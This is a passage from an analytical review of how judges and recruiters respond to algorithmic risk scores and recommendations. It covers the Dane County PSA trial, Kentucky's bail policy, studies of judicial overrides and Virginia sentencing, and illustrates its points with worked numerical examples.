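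The reviewers' tasks also differed. When a manager at one of Hoffman's firms hired a yellow applicant, a green one did not get the job. A recruiter at Jobindex could add people from the rest of the database and still keep the ranker's best suggestions. Individual recruiters also mattered less at Jobindex, where differences between them accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, perhaps because they all used the same search engine. At Hoffman's firms, some managers made many more exceptions than others. An employer with a few unreliable managers could limit their discretion, but that would achieve little at Jobindex.

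To separate these explanations, researchers would need an employer that randomly chose who saw the tool's advice, recorded every override and then followed the people hired. Few get such access. The test company in Hoffman's study stayed anonymous, Cowgill does not name the employer he studied, and Kaya works for Jobindex. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which tracked the same applicants across several employers that used hiring algorithms, says that limited access to data holds back research in this field and urges policymakers to create new ways for independent researchers to get it.

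## What changes when judges receive a risk score

Courts record bail decisions and later arrests, so researchers can measure a tool's effect on judges more directly than its effect on recruiters. The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, and from Kentucky. A randomised trial in Dane County found that showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, changed few decisions and had no clear effect on their errors. In Kentucky, a new recommendation changed decisions a great deal.

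### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can count all of a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives signature bonds to 750 of 1,000 defendants and sets cash bail for the other 250. Of the 750, 220 commit a new crime, and these are the judge's false negatives. The false positives are the defendants among the 250 who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, but nobody knows how many there are. The judge made 220 mistakes if every cash bail decision was right and 470 if every one was wrong.

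A researcher could assume that defendants given cash bail would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made a similar assumption in a rough simulation for a sentencing tool in Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this ignores information the judge has but the score leaves out. If the judge set cash bail because of a threat in the police affidavit, that defendant was probably more dangerous than others with the same score.

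Differences between judges offer a better way to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. In courts that assign cases at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release some people whom the strict ones would have detained. Researchers can use the behaviour of those people after release to estimate what the strict judges' detainees would have done. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in 2018 to compare judges with a machine-learning model, though they had to test a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. They estimated that following the model could cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%. These figures assume that judges follow the model's advice, which judges with real tools often do not.

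A trial that gives or withholds the score at random can measure the effect on judges who remain free to ignore it. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a right decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. If chance decides which hearings have the score, about the same share of defendants would be harmless on a signature bond in both groups, and in each group

share harmless = share harmless with a signature bond + share harmless with cash bail.

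Court records show the true negatives, defendants who were released and did not offend, but not the false positives, defendants who were detained but would not have offended. The two add up to the same total in both groups, so if one group has more true negatives, it must have fewer false positives by the same number. The trial can therefore measure the difference in false positives between the groups, though not the number in either. False negatives are visible in both groups. The method also requires that defendants do not change their behaviour because the judge saw a score, which is plausible, since most would not know.

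### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County experiment as the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in sequence as they entered the system. The judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history only if the case number's last digit was even. Nobody except the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. Staff calculated the PSA for every case, so the researchers know what it would have recommended even when the judge did not see it.

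The published results use cases from the first 12 months, each followed for a year. They include only each person's first hearing in that period, which leaves 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues still described their results as an illustration of the method on interim data.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
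|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

In the trial, the judge went against the PSA's recommendation in 24.5% of cases after seeing it, and disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases without seeing it. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the judge went against the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure only measures how often the two disagreed when the judge had not seen the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges in the trial followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but 70% is the agreement rate without it.

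Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 200 trials, so the PSA had some influence. It did not make the judge more lenient or severe overall, with 705 signature bonds in each group, but it changed who received them. Among defendants recommended for a signature bond, the share who received one rose from 85% to 89%. Among those recommended for cash bail, the share who had to post cash rose from 43% to 52%.

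We can test whether these changes reduced errors by applying the method to the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes. The counts come from a slightly earlier version of the data.

| Per 1,000 hearings | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Per 1,000 hearings, there were 11 fewer false negatives with the PSA. There were also 7 more harmless people with signature bonds, so there were 7 fewer false positives (harmless people without signature bonds). This drop is the same however many defendants would have been harmless. If 650 of every 1,000 would have been, false positives fell from 126 to 119, and if 700 would have been, they fell from 176 to 169.

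In total, there were 17 or 18 fewer errors per 1,000 hearings, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly two times in three. The data are compatible with anything from about 90 fewer errors to 55 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjust for defendants' characteristics, report no change in the misclassification rate (the share of wrong decisions). They chart the differences without giving the numbers, and none of the differences is statistically significant for new crime, new violent crime or missed court dates.

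A trial of this size was unlikely to detect an improvement, because so few decisions changed. Suppose the judge only switched towards the PSA's advice, and did so in 56 of every 1,000 cases. If the PSA was right in 60% of those, the switches would have corrected about 34 decisions and made about 22 wrong, a net gain of about 11. Even the full trial, with roughly 4,700 cases, would be too small to detect that reliably. The result rules out a large improvement, but the advice may still have helped in the cases where the judge took it.

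### Why better advice may have had little room to help

Some defendants given cash bail pay it and are released. In Imai and colleagues' data, 110 of the 481 defendants with cash bail (23%) committed a new crime during the follow-up, compared with 29% of those with signature bonds. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a cash bail decision as right if the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if he also offended on cash bail. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what the defendant would do under each option.

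Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis does consider both options. It divides defendants into "safe" ones, who would cause no trouble with or without cash bail, "risky" ones, who would cause trouble either way, and those who would cause trouble only without cash bail. For missed court dates, they estimated that 67% of defendants were safe and 20% were risky, which leaves 13% for whom cash bail would have made the difference. If this is about right, a perfect tool could prevent missed court dates among only about one defendant in eight, although it could also spare many safe defendants from cash bail.

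These shares depend on the assumption that the researchers' data include everything the judge knew that was relevant to risk. Imai and colleagues doubt this because defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job and family. They repeated the analysis with different assumptions about the missing information and got largely similar results, except that the estimates for women became much less certain.

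Imai and colleagues also found hints of a difference by gender, although the PSA does not use gender. Women received signature bonds in 79% of hearings without the PSA and 84% with it, while for men the share fell from 74% to 72%. The researchers suggest that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards higher-risk men. However, only 400 of the defendants were women, and chance could easily have produced the raw differences. The researchers found no clear effect on racial differences.

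The 2025 article does not give the number of judges. It refers to "the same human judge" in both groups, which makes the comparison cleaner, but the results may reflect the habits of one or two people. Because the judge saw the PSA at every other hearing, habits may also have carried over to the hearings without it, as can happen in any trial that randomises case by case. The researchers kept only each defendant's first hearing to limit such effects, though a judge could still learn from other people's cases. They report a check that found no sign of carryover.

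### The PSA and a language model without a judge

No defendant in the trial had his bail set by the PSA alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions. Cases where the two agreed do not affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the records show which was right. They do not show this for the 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge, without seeing the PSA, set cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the PSA, using the group where the judge did see it to narrow the range.

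Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. They conclude that the PSA's decisions are less accurate than the judge's. The evidence is stronger for new violent crime, where the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher. For new crime, the overall range of possible differences in total errors was too wide to show whether the PSA or the judge made fewer.

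Whether the judge or the PSA does better also depends on how bad one thinks each error is. For new crime, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, they favour neither. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

The result reflects both the PSA's scores and the table Dane County used to turn them into recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%. A more lenient table would have produced fewer false positives from the same scores, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the county's original cut-offs than against the PSA's predictions.

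The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open-source language model, to choose between cash bail and release for each defendant, using the same facts that go into the PSA. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, with many more false positives in every subgroup and generally no significant difference in false negatives. The test is weak evidence of what software could achieve, because the researchers prompted a general-purpose model instead of training one on bail outcomes, and they tested only one model, which is now old. They present the test as an illustration.

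They then looked for a rule about when to show judges the PSA. The best simple rule was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and relatively high scores for missed court dates and new crime. Compared with never showing it, this would reduce errors by about 1 percentage point. A rule about when judges should follow the PSA instead of deciding for themselves would reduce errors by less than that.

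### Kentucky's recommendation

The Dane County printout contained both scores and a recommendation, so the trial could not separate their effects. Kentucky's 2011 policy makes it possible to separate them, because judges there already had risk levels when the policy added a recommendation against money bail.

Megan Stevenson first studied the policy in 2018, and Albright credits her with one of the first papers to distinguish what algorithms could do in theory from what they do in practice. Stevenson estimated the combined effect of everything that changed in 2011, while Albright set out to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

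She first compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. Suppose decisions without money bail rose from 40% to 62% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and from 20% to 22% for high-risk defendants. The 2-point rise would reflect whatever else was happening in the courts, so the policy's effect would be the other 20 points, or half of the original 40%. This comparison produced the rise of about 50% mentioned earlier, and the gap between the two groups had not been widening before the policy.

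Albright also compared defendants with risk scores just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These defendants are nearly identical, but only those below the cut-off got the lenient recommendation. Judges had already treated the two risk levels differently before the policy, so she measured how much the gap between the two sides grew after it. By this measure, lenient bail rose by about 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

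Both figures include the effect of the policy's separate requirement that judges consider the risk levels. To remove that effect, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. She compared judges' responses to that boundary before and after the policy and estimated that they had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. From this she derived the range of 30–40% for the recommendation alone.

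A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, such as missed hearings, pending cases or convictions. Any judge can see that these defendants are low risk, so judges learn nothing new from the risk level. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points after the policy.

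### Less blame for following advice

Albright explains these results by what a mistake costs the judge. In a simplified version of her model, a judge requires money bail when

p × m > d,

where p is the chance that a released defendant will be arrested again or miss court, m is what this would cost the judge, and d is what the judge sees as the cost of detention. If d is 1 and m is 5, the judge requires money bail for anyone with a risk above 20%. Now suppose official advice recommends release, and sharing the blame with whoever wrote it lowers m to, say, 4. The threshold rises to 25%, and defendants with risks between 20% and 25% no longer have to pay, although the judge's view of their risk is the same as before.

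The increase in lenient bail is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but weaker evidence that it worked by reducing their concern about blame. Judges may have been complying with state policy or accepting the default to save effort, or the recommendation may have changed their preferences, as in a theoretical model Albright cites. The results for defendants without risk factors fit these alternatives at least as well as the blame explanation, since a judge runs little risk of blame by releasing someone with no record.

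The blame explanation could apply to strict recommendations too, because releasing someone against official advice leaves a judge more open to blame. In Dane County, the judge did give fewer signature bonds to defendants with a cash bail recommendation after seeing the PSA, but the trial was not designed to test why.

Albright points to two other cases in which recommendations seem to have had large effects. A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that when calculation mistakes made the recommendations in sentencing guidelines too high or too low, the sentences judges gave changed too. These guidelines are older and simpler than risk tools. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of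 the fall came from removing the recommendations.

Judges in Dane County responded much less. The share of defendants with that recommendation who received signature bonds rose from 85% to 89%, a relative increase of about 4%, compared with 30–40% near Kentucky's cut-off. Judges in Dane County were already giving signature bonds to most defendants, so they had less room to become more lenient. Kentucky's recommendation was also a statewide policy, and judges there had a duty to consider the risk levels, while Dane County's judge received a printout at half of the hearings. These differences probably matter, but two places are too few to show which matters most.

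Albright's figures also measure the bail that judges set, not how many people left jail. Some defendants can pay money bail, and others stay in custody even when no money bail is set, because another authority has asked the jail to hold them. A 40% rise in lenient bail could therefore mean a much smaller rise in releases.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review finds "at most modest effects" in both bail and sentencing, and concludes that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This conclusion fits Dane County well, but it has less support than it appears to.

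The review relies partly on a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues. It describes the reductions in that analysis as small, but the odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63. If 30% of defendants would otherwise go to jail or prison, that ratio lowers the share to about 21%, which is a large drop. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would lower a 30% rate to about 27%. The stronger reason to discount these figures is the quality of the studies. More than half had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low, so it can't establish whether the effects are modest or large.

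Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the Dane County trial as reasonably powered and treat its null result as a sign that the technology is "far from having a transformative impact". That conclusion is fair because the trial would have detected a transformative effect. But it could have missed smaller gains or losses that would still matter to a court, and it tested only one tool in one county.

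The review cites neither Stevenson's nor Albright's study of Kentucky. Kentucky is the clearest American example of judges changing their decisions in response to a tool's advice, so omitting it makes the effects on decisions look smaller than they can be. Albright's findings do not contradict the verdict on accuracy, because a judge who sets less money bail is not necessarily making fewer mistakes.

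The finding on over-reliance also needs care, because selective labels hide most wrong advice to detain. The judge in Dane County followed more cash bail recommendations after seeing the PSA, and following the PSA alone would have led to too much cash bail. If many of the extra cash bail decisions were unnecessary, the judge over-relied on the PSA, but the trial found no rise in false positives. The sentencing guidelines study comes closer to showing over-reliance, because judges' sentences moved towards miscalculated recommendations. In Albright's study, judges responded to advice about defendants without risk factors even though it gave them no new information, but that advice was probably good.

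The long-term effect is even less certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that the Virginia sentencing tool's influence on judges declined over time. This counts against the fear that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves, at least in Virginia. The published data from Dane County cover only the first year of the trial, so they cannot show whether the extra 5.6 points of agreement grew or faded after that.

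## When judges override a risk score

The judge in Dane County went against the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of hearings even after seeing it. A judge may override a score because of information it leaves out, which should improve the decision. An override may also be a mistake, or serve an aim the score does not measure, such as keeping a young person out of jail. Researchers have looked for all three in American courts. The largest study of bail overrides finds that they are mostly mistakes, while a study of sentencing in Virginia suggests that some apparent mistakes reflect judges' different aims.

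### Overrides in one American city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies an unnamed large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's own tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6 and release otherwise, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of the 37,855 cases.

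Judges received a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also included facts the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and warnings from court staff about a threat to a witness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges knew.

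Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. They did pay attention to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its advice changed from release to detention.

These figures record whether a defendant left jail, which is not always what the judge intended. Angelova and colleagues count people who paid money bail as released and people who could not pay as detained. Of the 3,142 defendants released against the tool's advice, 82% had been given money bail. Some of the judges may have expected the bail to keep the defendant in jail.

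### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

Strict judges usually see less misconduct among the defendants they release than lenient judges do, because they release fewer risky people. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15%. If only 10 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, or 12.5%, the judge's misconduct rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than the tool's. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the tool did, but released more or fewer of them, would show no difference.

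Nobody knows how all of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have behaved, because the judge kept some of them in jail (the selective labels problem). The researchers estimated this from differences between the 62 judges, who worked in shifts, so chance largely decided which judge a defendant got. For each possible cut-off in the score, the researchers took the defendants below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone below the cut-off. The estimate was 11.5% for the lowest-scoring 69% of defendants, 13.8% for all those the tool recommended releasing, and 14.7% for everyone.

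On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the tool's at the same release rates. After allowing for chance variation, the researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better.

The judges released 83% of defendants, slightly fewer than the 84.5% the tool recommended releasing, and 15.9% of those they released missed court or were arrested again. Following the recommendations would have lowered that rate to 13.8%. Among people released against the tool's advice, the rate was 29%, about twice the rate for those whom both the tool and the judge favoured releasing. A rough calculation from the paper's estimates suggests that only about one in ten of the people held against the tool's advice would have missed court or been arrested again if released, and fewer than one in four even at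 the upper end of the margin of error.

These figures also give q, the tool's accuracy on overridden cases. The tool was right for about 29% of the people judges released against its advice and about 90% of the people they detained against its advice. If releasing a risky defendant is as bad as detaining a safe one, the lenient overrides raised accuracy and the strict ones lowered it. The judges did worse than the tool overall because they released some risky defendants and detained a larger number of safer ones.

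The paper also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This claim is much weaker because it depends on the 14.7% estimate for everyone, which requires knowing how the highest-risk defendants would have behaved, and judges detained nearly half of those. If 14.7% is right, only about 9% of the people whom both the tool and the judge wanted to detain would have got into trouble, compared with 29% of those released despite the same recommendation. That would mean judges detained much safer people than they released, which is hard to believe. If the true figure for everyone were 16%, just over one standard error higher, the two groups would have been about equally risky.

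The results under other assumptions and for other outcomes point the same way:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants with felony charges | 78% | 14% |
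| Defendants without felony charges | 81% | 80% |

In every version, most judges did worse than the tool. The share who did worse than random ranges from 14% to 92%, so the study doesn't show whether most judges did worse than random.

### What separated the better judges

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who beat the tool. The researchers divided the judges into 43 who were very likely to have done worse than the tool and 19 others. The group of 19 is larger than the 10% of judges who beat the tool, so it probably includes some who did not. On average, the misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's for the 19 judges and 3.5 points higher for the 43. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half, which suggests that the differences were not just luck.

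Both groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, so in this city a judge's override rate was a poor predictor of the quality of the overrides. In Hoffman's study of hiring, by contrast, managers who made more exceptions had worse results.

Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not clearly distinguish the 19 stronger judges from the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges, but this estimate has a wide margin of error and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes the other characteristics. The link with police work still holds on a finer measure of performance.

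To find out what the stronger judges did differently, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The groups therefore seem to differ in how they used information the tool did not have.

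Some of this information was in the reports. The weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, compared with 3 points for the stronger judges. The researchers say such an address does little to predict misconduct. The weaker judges also gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult, which helps predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the 62 judges completed, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges put more on demographic facts such as race. The sample is small, but it is consistent with the court records.

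The groups also set different conditions. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same score. The stronger judges were about 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. Supervision or treatment may itself keep people out of trouble, so part of the stronger judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions of who was dangerous.

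The clearest sign of error is how judges reacted to an unrelated case. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, the release rate for other defendants fell. It was 5.4 percentage points lower over the judge's next four shifts, though it had returned to normal by the fourth. The drop was mainly among people whom the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct did not measurably change. Release rates fell by 5.6 points for the weaker judges and rose by 0.2 for the stronger ones, although a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in sixteen.

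The later defendants were no different from the earlier ones, so their risk cannot explain the stricter decisions. The judge may have overestimated the danger because a violent case was fresh in mind, or may have estimated it correctly but become more afraid of being blamed for a release. The second explanation would mean that the judge's aim had changed.

### Young defendants in Virginia

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could treat a worse prediction as a worse decision. Sentencing judges can legally also consider other factors, including how blameworthy the offender is.

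Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined what happened when Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep many low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative sentence for those who scored below a cut-off, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

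The scores influenced judges. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternative sentences. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, but total incarceration did not change.

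Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, as they should have if they had helped judges decide whom to imprison. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The researchers found no sign that prison itself had made high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. Their own prediction model, like the state's tool, could sort offenders by risk to some degree, but it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

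Part of the explanation was age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges were systematically lenient towards them. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and compared that with what judges did:

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always followed the tool |
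|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less culpable. A judge may therefore accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the tool as "suggestive of alternative objectives". The caution is warranted because a judge's motives cannot be inferred from the sentence alone. Some judges may instead have thought the score exaggerated the danger from young people, which would be an error of prediction. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask judges to estimate the risk before choosing the sentence.

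Virginia designed the sex-offence part of the system only to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but the scores reduced sentences for sex offences overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political criticism, though they did not test this directly. Albright's explanation of the effect of recommendations in Kentucky is similar.

### Can the data distinguish an error from a different aim?

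A judge who knows every defendant's exact risk could still look worse than the tool in a comparison like that of Angelova and colleagues. Suppose 100 defendants include 20 young people, each with a 40% risk of misconduct, and 80 older people, half with a 10% risk and half with a 30% risk. If the tool releases 80 people, it will choose all the older ones, and 16 of them (20%) will commit misconduct. A judge who knows these risks but does not want to jail young people might release the 20 young defendants and the 60 safest older ones, of whom 18 (22.5%) will commit misconduct. The judge would appear to be 2.5 points worse than the tool at predicting misconduct, about the same as the average gap in the study, despite making no mistakes about risk.

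Leniency towards young defendants does not seem to explain why most judges did worse than the tool. If it did, the gap should have shrunk when Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis within age groups. But 84% of judges did worse than the tool among defendants aged 25 or younger, and 90% did worse among those aged 26 or older. The results were similar when the researchers divided defendants by race, education and the seriousness of the charge. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so concern for racial equality does not seem to explain the others' poorer results.

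These checks make it unlikely that a different aim accounts for most of the gap. They can't rule out aims that cut across the groups, such as letting a parent go home to young children. Bail law would not allow such an aim to override the risk, so the release would be an unlawful use of discretion rather than a failure to predict. Training in risk assessment might help a judge who mispredicts the risk, but it would do little for one who understands the risk and has another aim.

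### Judges' own explanations

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those assigned to bail hearings in four large urban courts, about how they used risk scores in these hearings. The judges described using the scores selectively, for reasons that included all three kinds of override.

Some judges relied on the score when they had no time to read the file. Others used it only when it was very high or very low. Many overrode it when they thought it left out something important or gave too much weight to something trivial. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old man charged with having a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. She also worried that the tool ignored weapons. Later, in court, she detained a man with a low score who was charged with a violent felony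 involving a high-capacity gun magazine, and said the charge outweighed the score.

The magazine was private information in that the tool did not use it. It may or may not have made the man more likely to miss court or be arrested again. Garcia may have thought that it did, or she may have felt that such a serious charge called for detention whatever the risk. The two reasons would look the same in court records.

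The judges also feared news stories about people they had released, but said nobody held them to account in the same way for detaining someone unnecessarily. One admitted using scores to justify releasing a defendant when the victim wanted him locked up. Esthappan concludes that judges cite or ignore scores depending on whether the scores are politically useful.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode recommendations to detain more than four times as often as recommendations to release. Fear of blame alone would produce the opposite pattern. Money bail may help explain the difference, because a judge who sets it has not plainly chosen to let the defendant go. The four courts are also in different places from the city, and the reasons judges are willing to give in interviews may not be why they made their decisions.

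Many Pennsylvania judges did not regularly consult a state sentencing tool, so they had little occasion to override it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges about the tool, which the state introduced in July 2020. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever changing a decision.

The tool gave judges little information. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk score from the form judges saw. The form showed only "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report on the defendant, which the commission hoped would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. But judges already had settled habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half of those interviewed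 did not find them useful. A report could take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks on the suggestion of a computer program.

Several judges did not know where the recommendation appeared, and one rang a supervisor during the interview because they did not believe their county used the tool. The start of the pandemic had disrupted the commission's training. Some judges objected that a formula could not capture a person's circumstances or might be racially biased, but Pruss found that these concerns were usually secondary. Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and some who disliked this tool supported others. She therefore argues that the way the state designed and introduced the tool explains the result better than distrust of algorithms does.

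Pruss discloses that she has campaigned against such technology, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part. However, the commission's own data also showed no change in how often judges ordered the reports. Most of the judges had not looked at the tool's advice, so counting how often their decisions matched or differed from it would not measure reliance or overrides.

### Why the Dane County judge did better than the tool

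Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA in Dane County would have produced more false positives than the judge's decisions did, while Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than their city's tool. The two studies made different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's recommendations as they stood, including the strict cut-off that added to the PSA's false positives. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that the tool would release the same share of people as each judge, so their comparison tests only how well the tool ranked defendants by risk.

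The same judge and the same tool could produce both results. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants would get into trouble if released:

| | Detained | Of those, would get into trouble | Wrongly detained | Wrongly released | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Tool with a strict cut-off | 360 | 150 | 210 | 150 | 360 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 250 | 115 | 135 | 185 | 320 |

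The judge makes fewer errors than the tool does with its strict cut-off, but more than the tool would make if it detained the same number of people as the judge does. The judge would therefore do better under Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, especially if wrongful detention counts for more, while the tool would do better under Angelova and colleagues' method.

The studies also defined decisions and outcomes differently. In Dane County, cash bail counted as the stricter decision whether or not the defendant paid it, but in the city, defendants who paid it counted as released. The Dane County researchers counted both kinds of error, whereas Angelova and colleagues mainly measured the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again.

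The Dane County judge may also have had more useful information. Commissioners there heard from the prosecution and the defence, while the city's judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good, like the 10% of the city's judges who beat their tool.

Angelova and colleagues got a more precise answer by assuming that a line through the judges' results could be extended. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not need that assumption, but their results for total errors were less conclusive. The results would be easier to compare if the PSA's cut-off were set so that it recommended cash bail as often as the Dane County judge imposed it.

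## How a reviewer's own bias enters the decision

Reviewers can follow or reject advice depending on whom it concerns or whether it matches what they already believe, which is called selective reliance. A reviewer's overall override rate can hide this because it combines all their cases. If a judge overrides 50% of recommendations for a group that makes up a quarter of the caseload and 10% for other defendants, the overall rate is 20%, which looks unremarkable.

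Selective reliance can cancel the benefit of a fair tool. Suppose a recruiter expects a female applicant to score 60 on a coding test and a male applicant to score 70, and the tool predicts 75 for both. The recruiter's final estimate depends on how much weight the tool's prediction gets:

| Weight given to the tool | Estimate for the woman | Estimate for the man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 10 |
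| 50% for both | 67.5 | 72.5 | 5 |
| 25% for the woman, 75% for the man | 63.75 | 73.75 | 10 |

In the last row, the recruiter relies on the tool as much, on average, as in the row above, but the gap is as wide as it was without the tool. This can happen without the recruiter intending it, because they see a high prediction for the man as confirming what they already thought and the same prediction for the woman as a mistake by the software.

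To detect this pattern, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the advice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which some participants see no advice, and many of the participants are lay people.

### Lay people predicting defendants' risk

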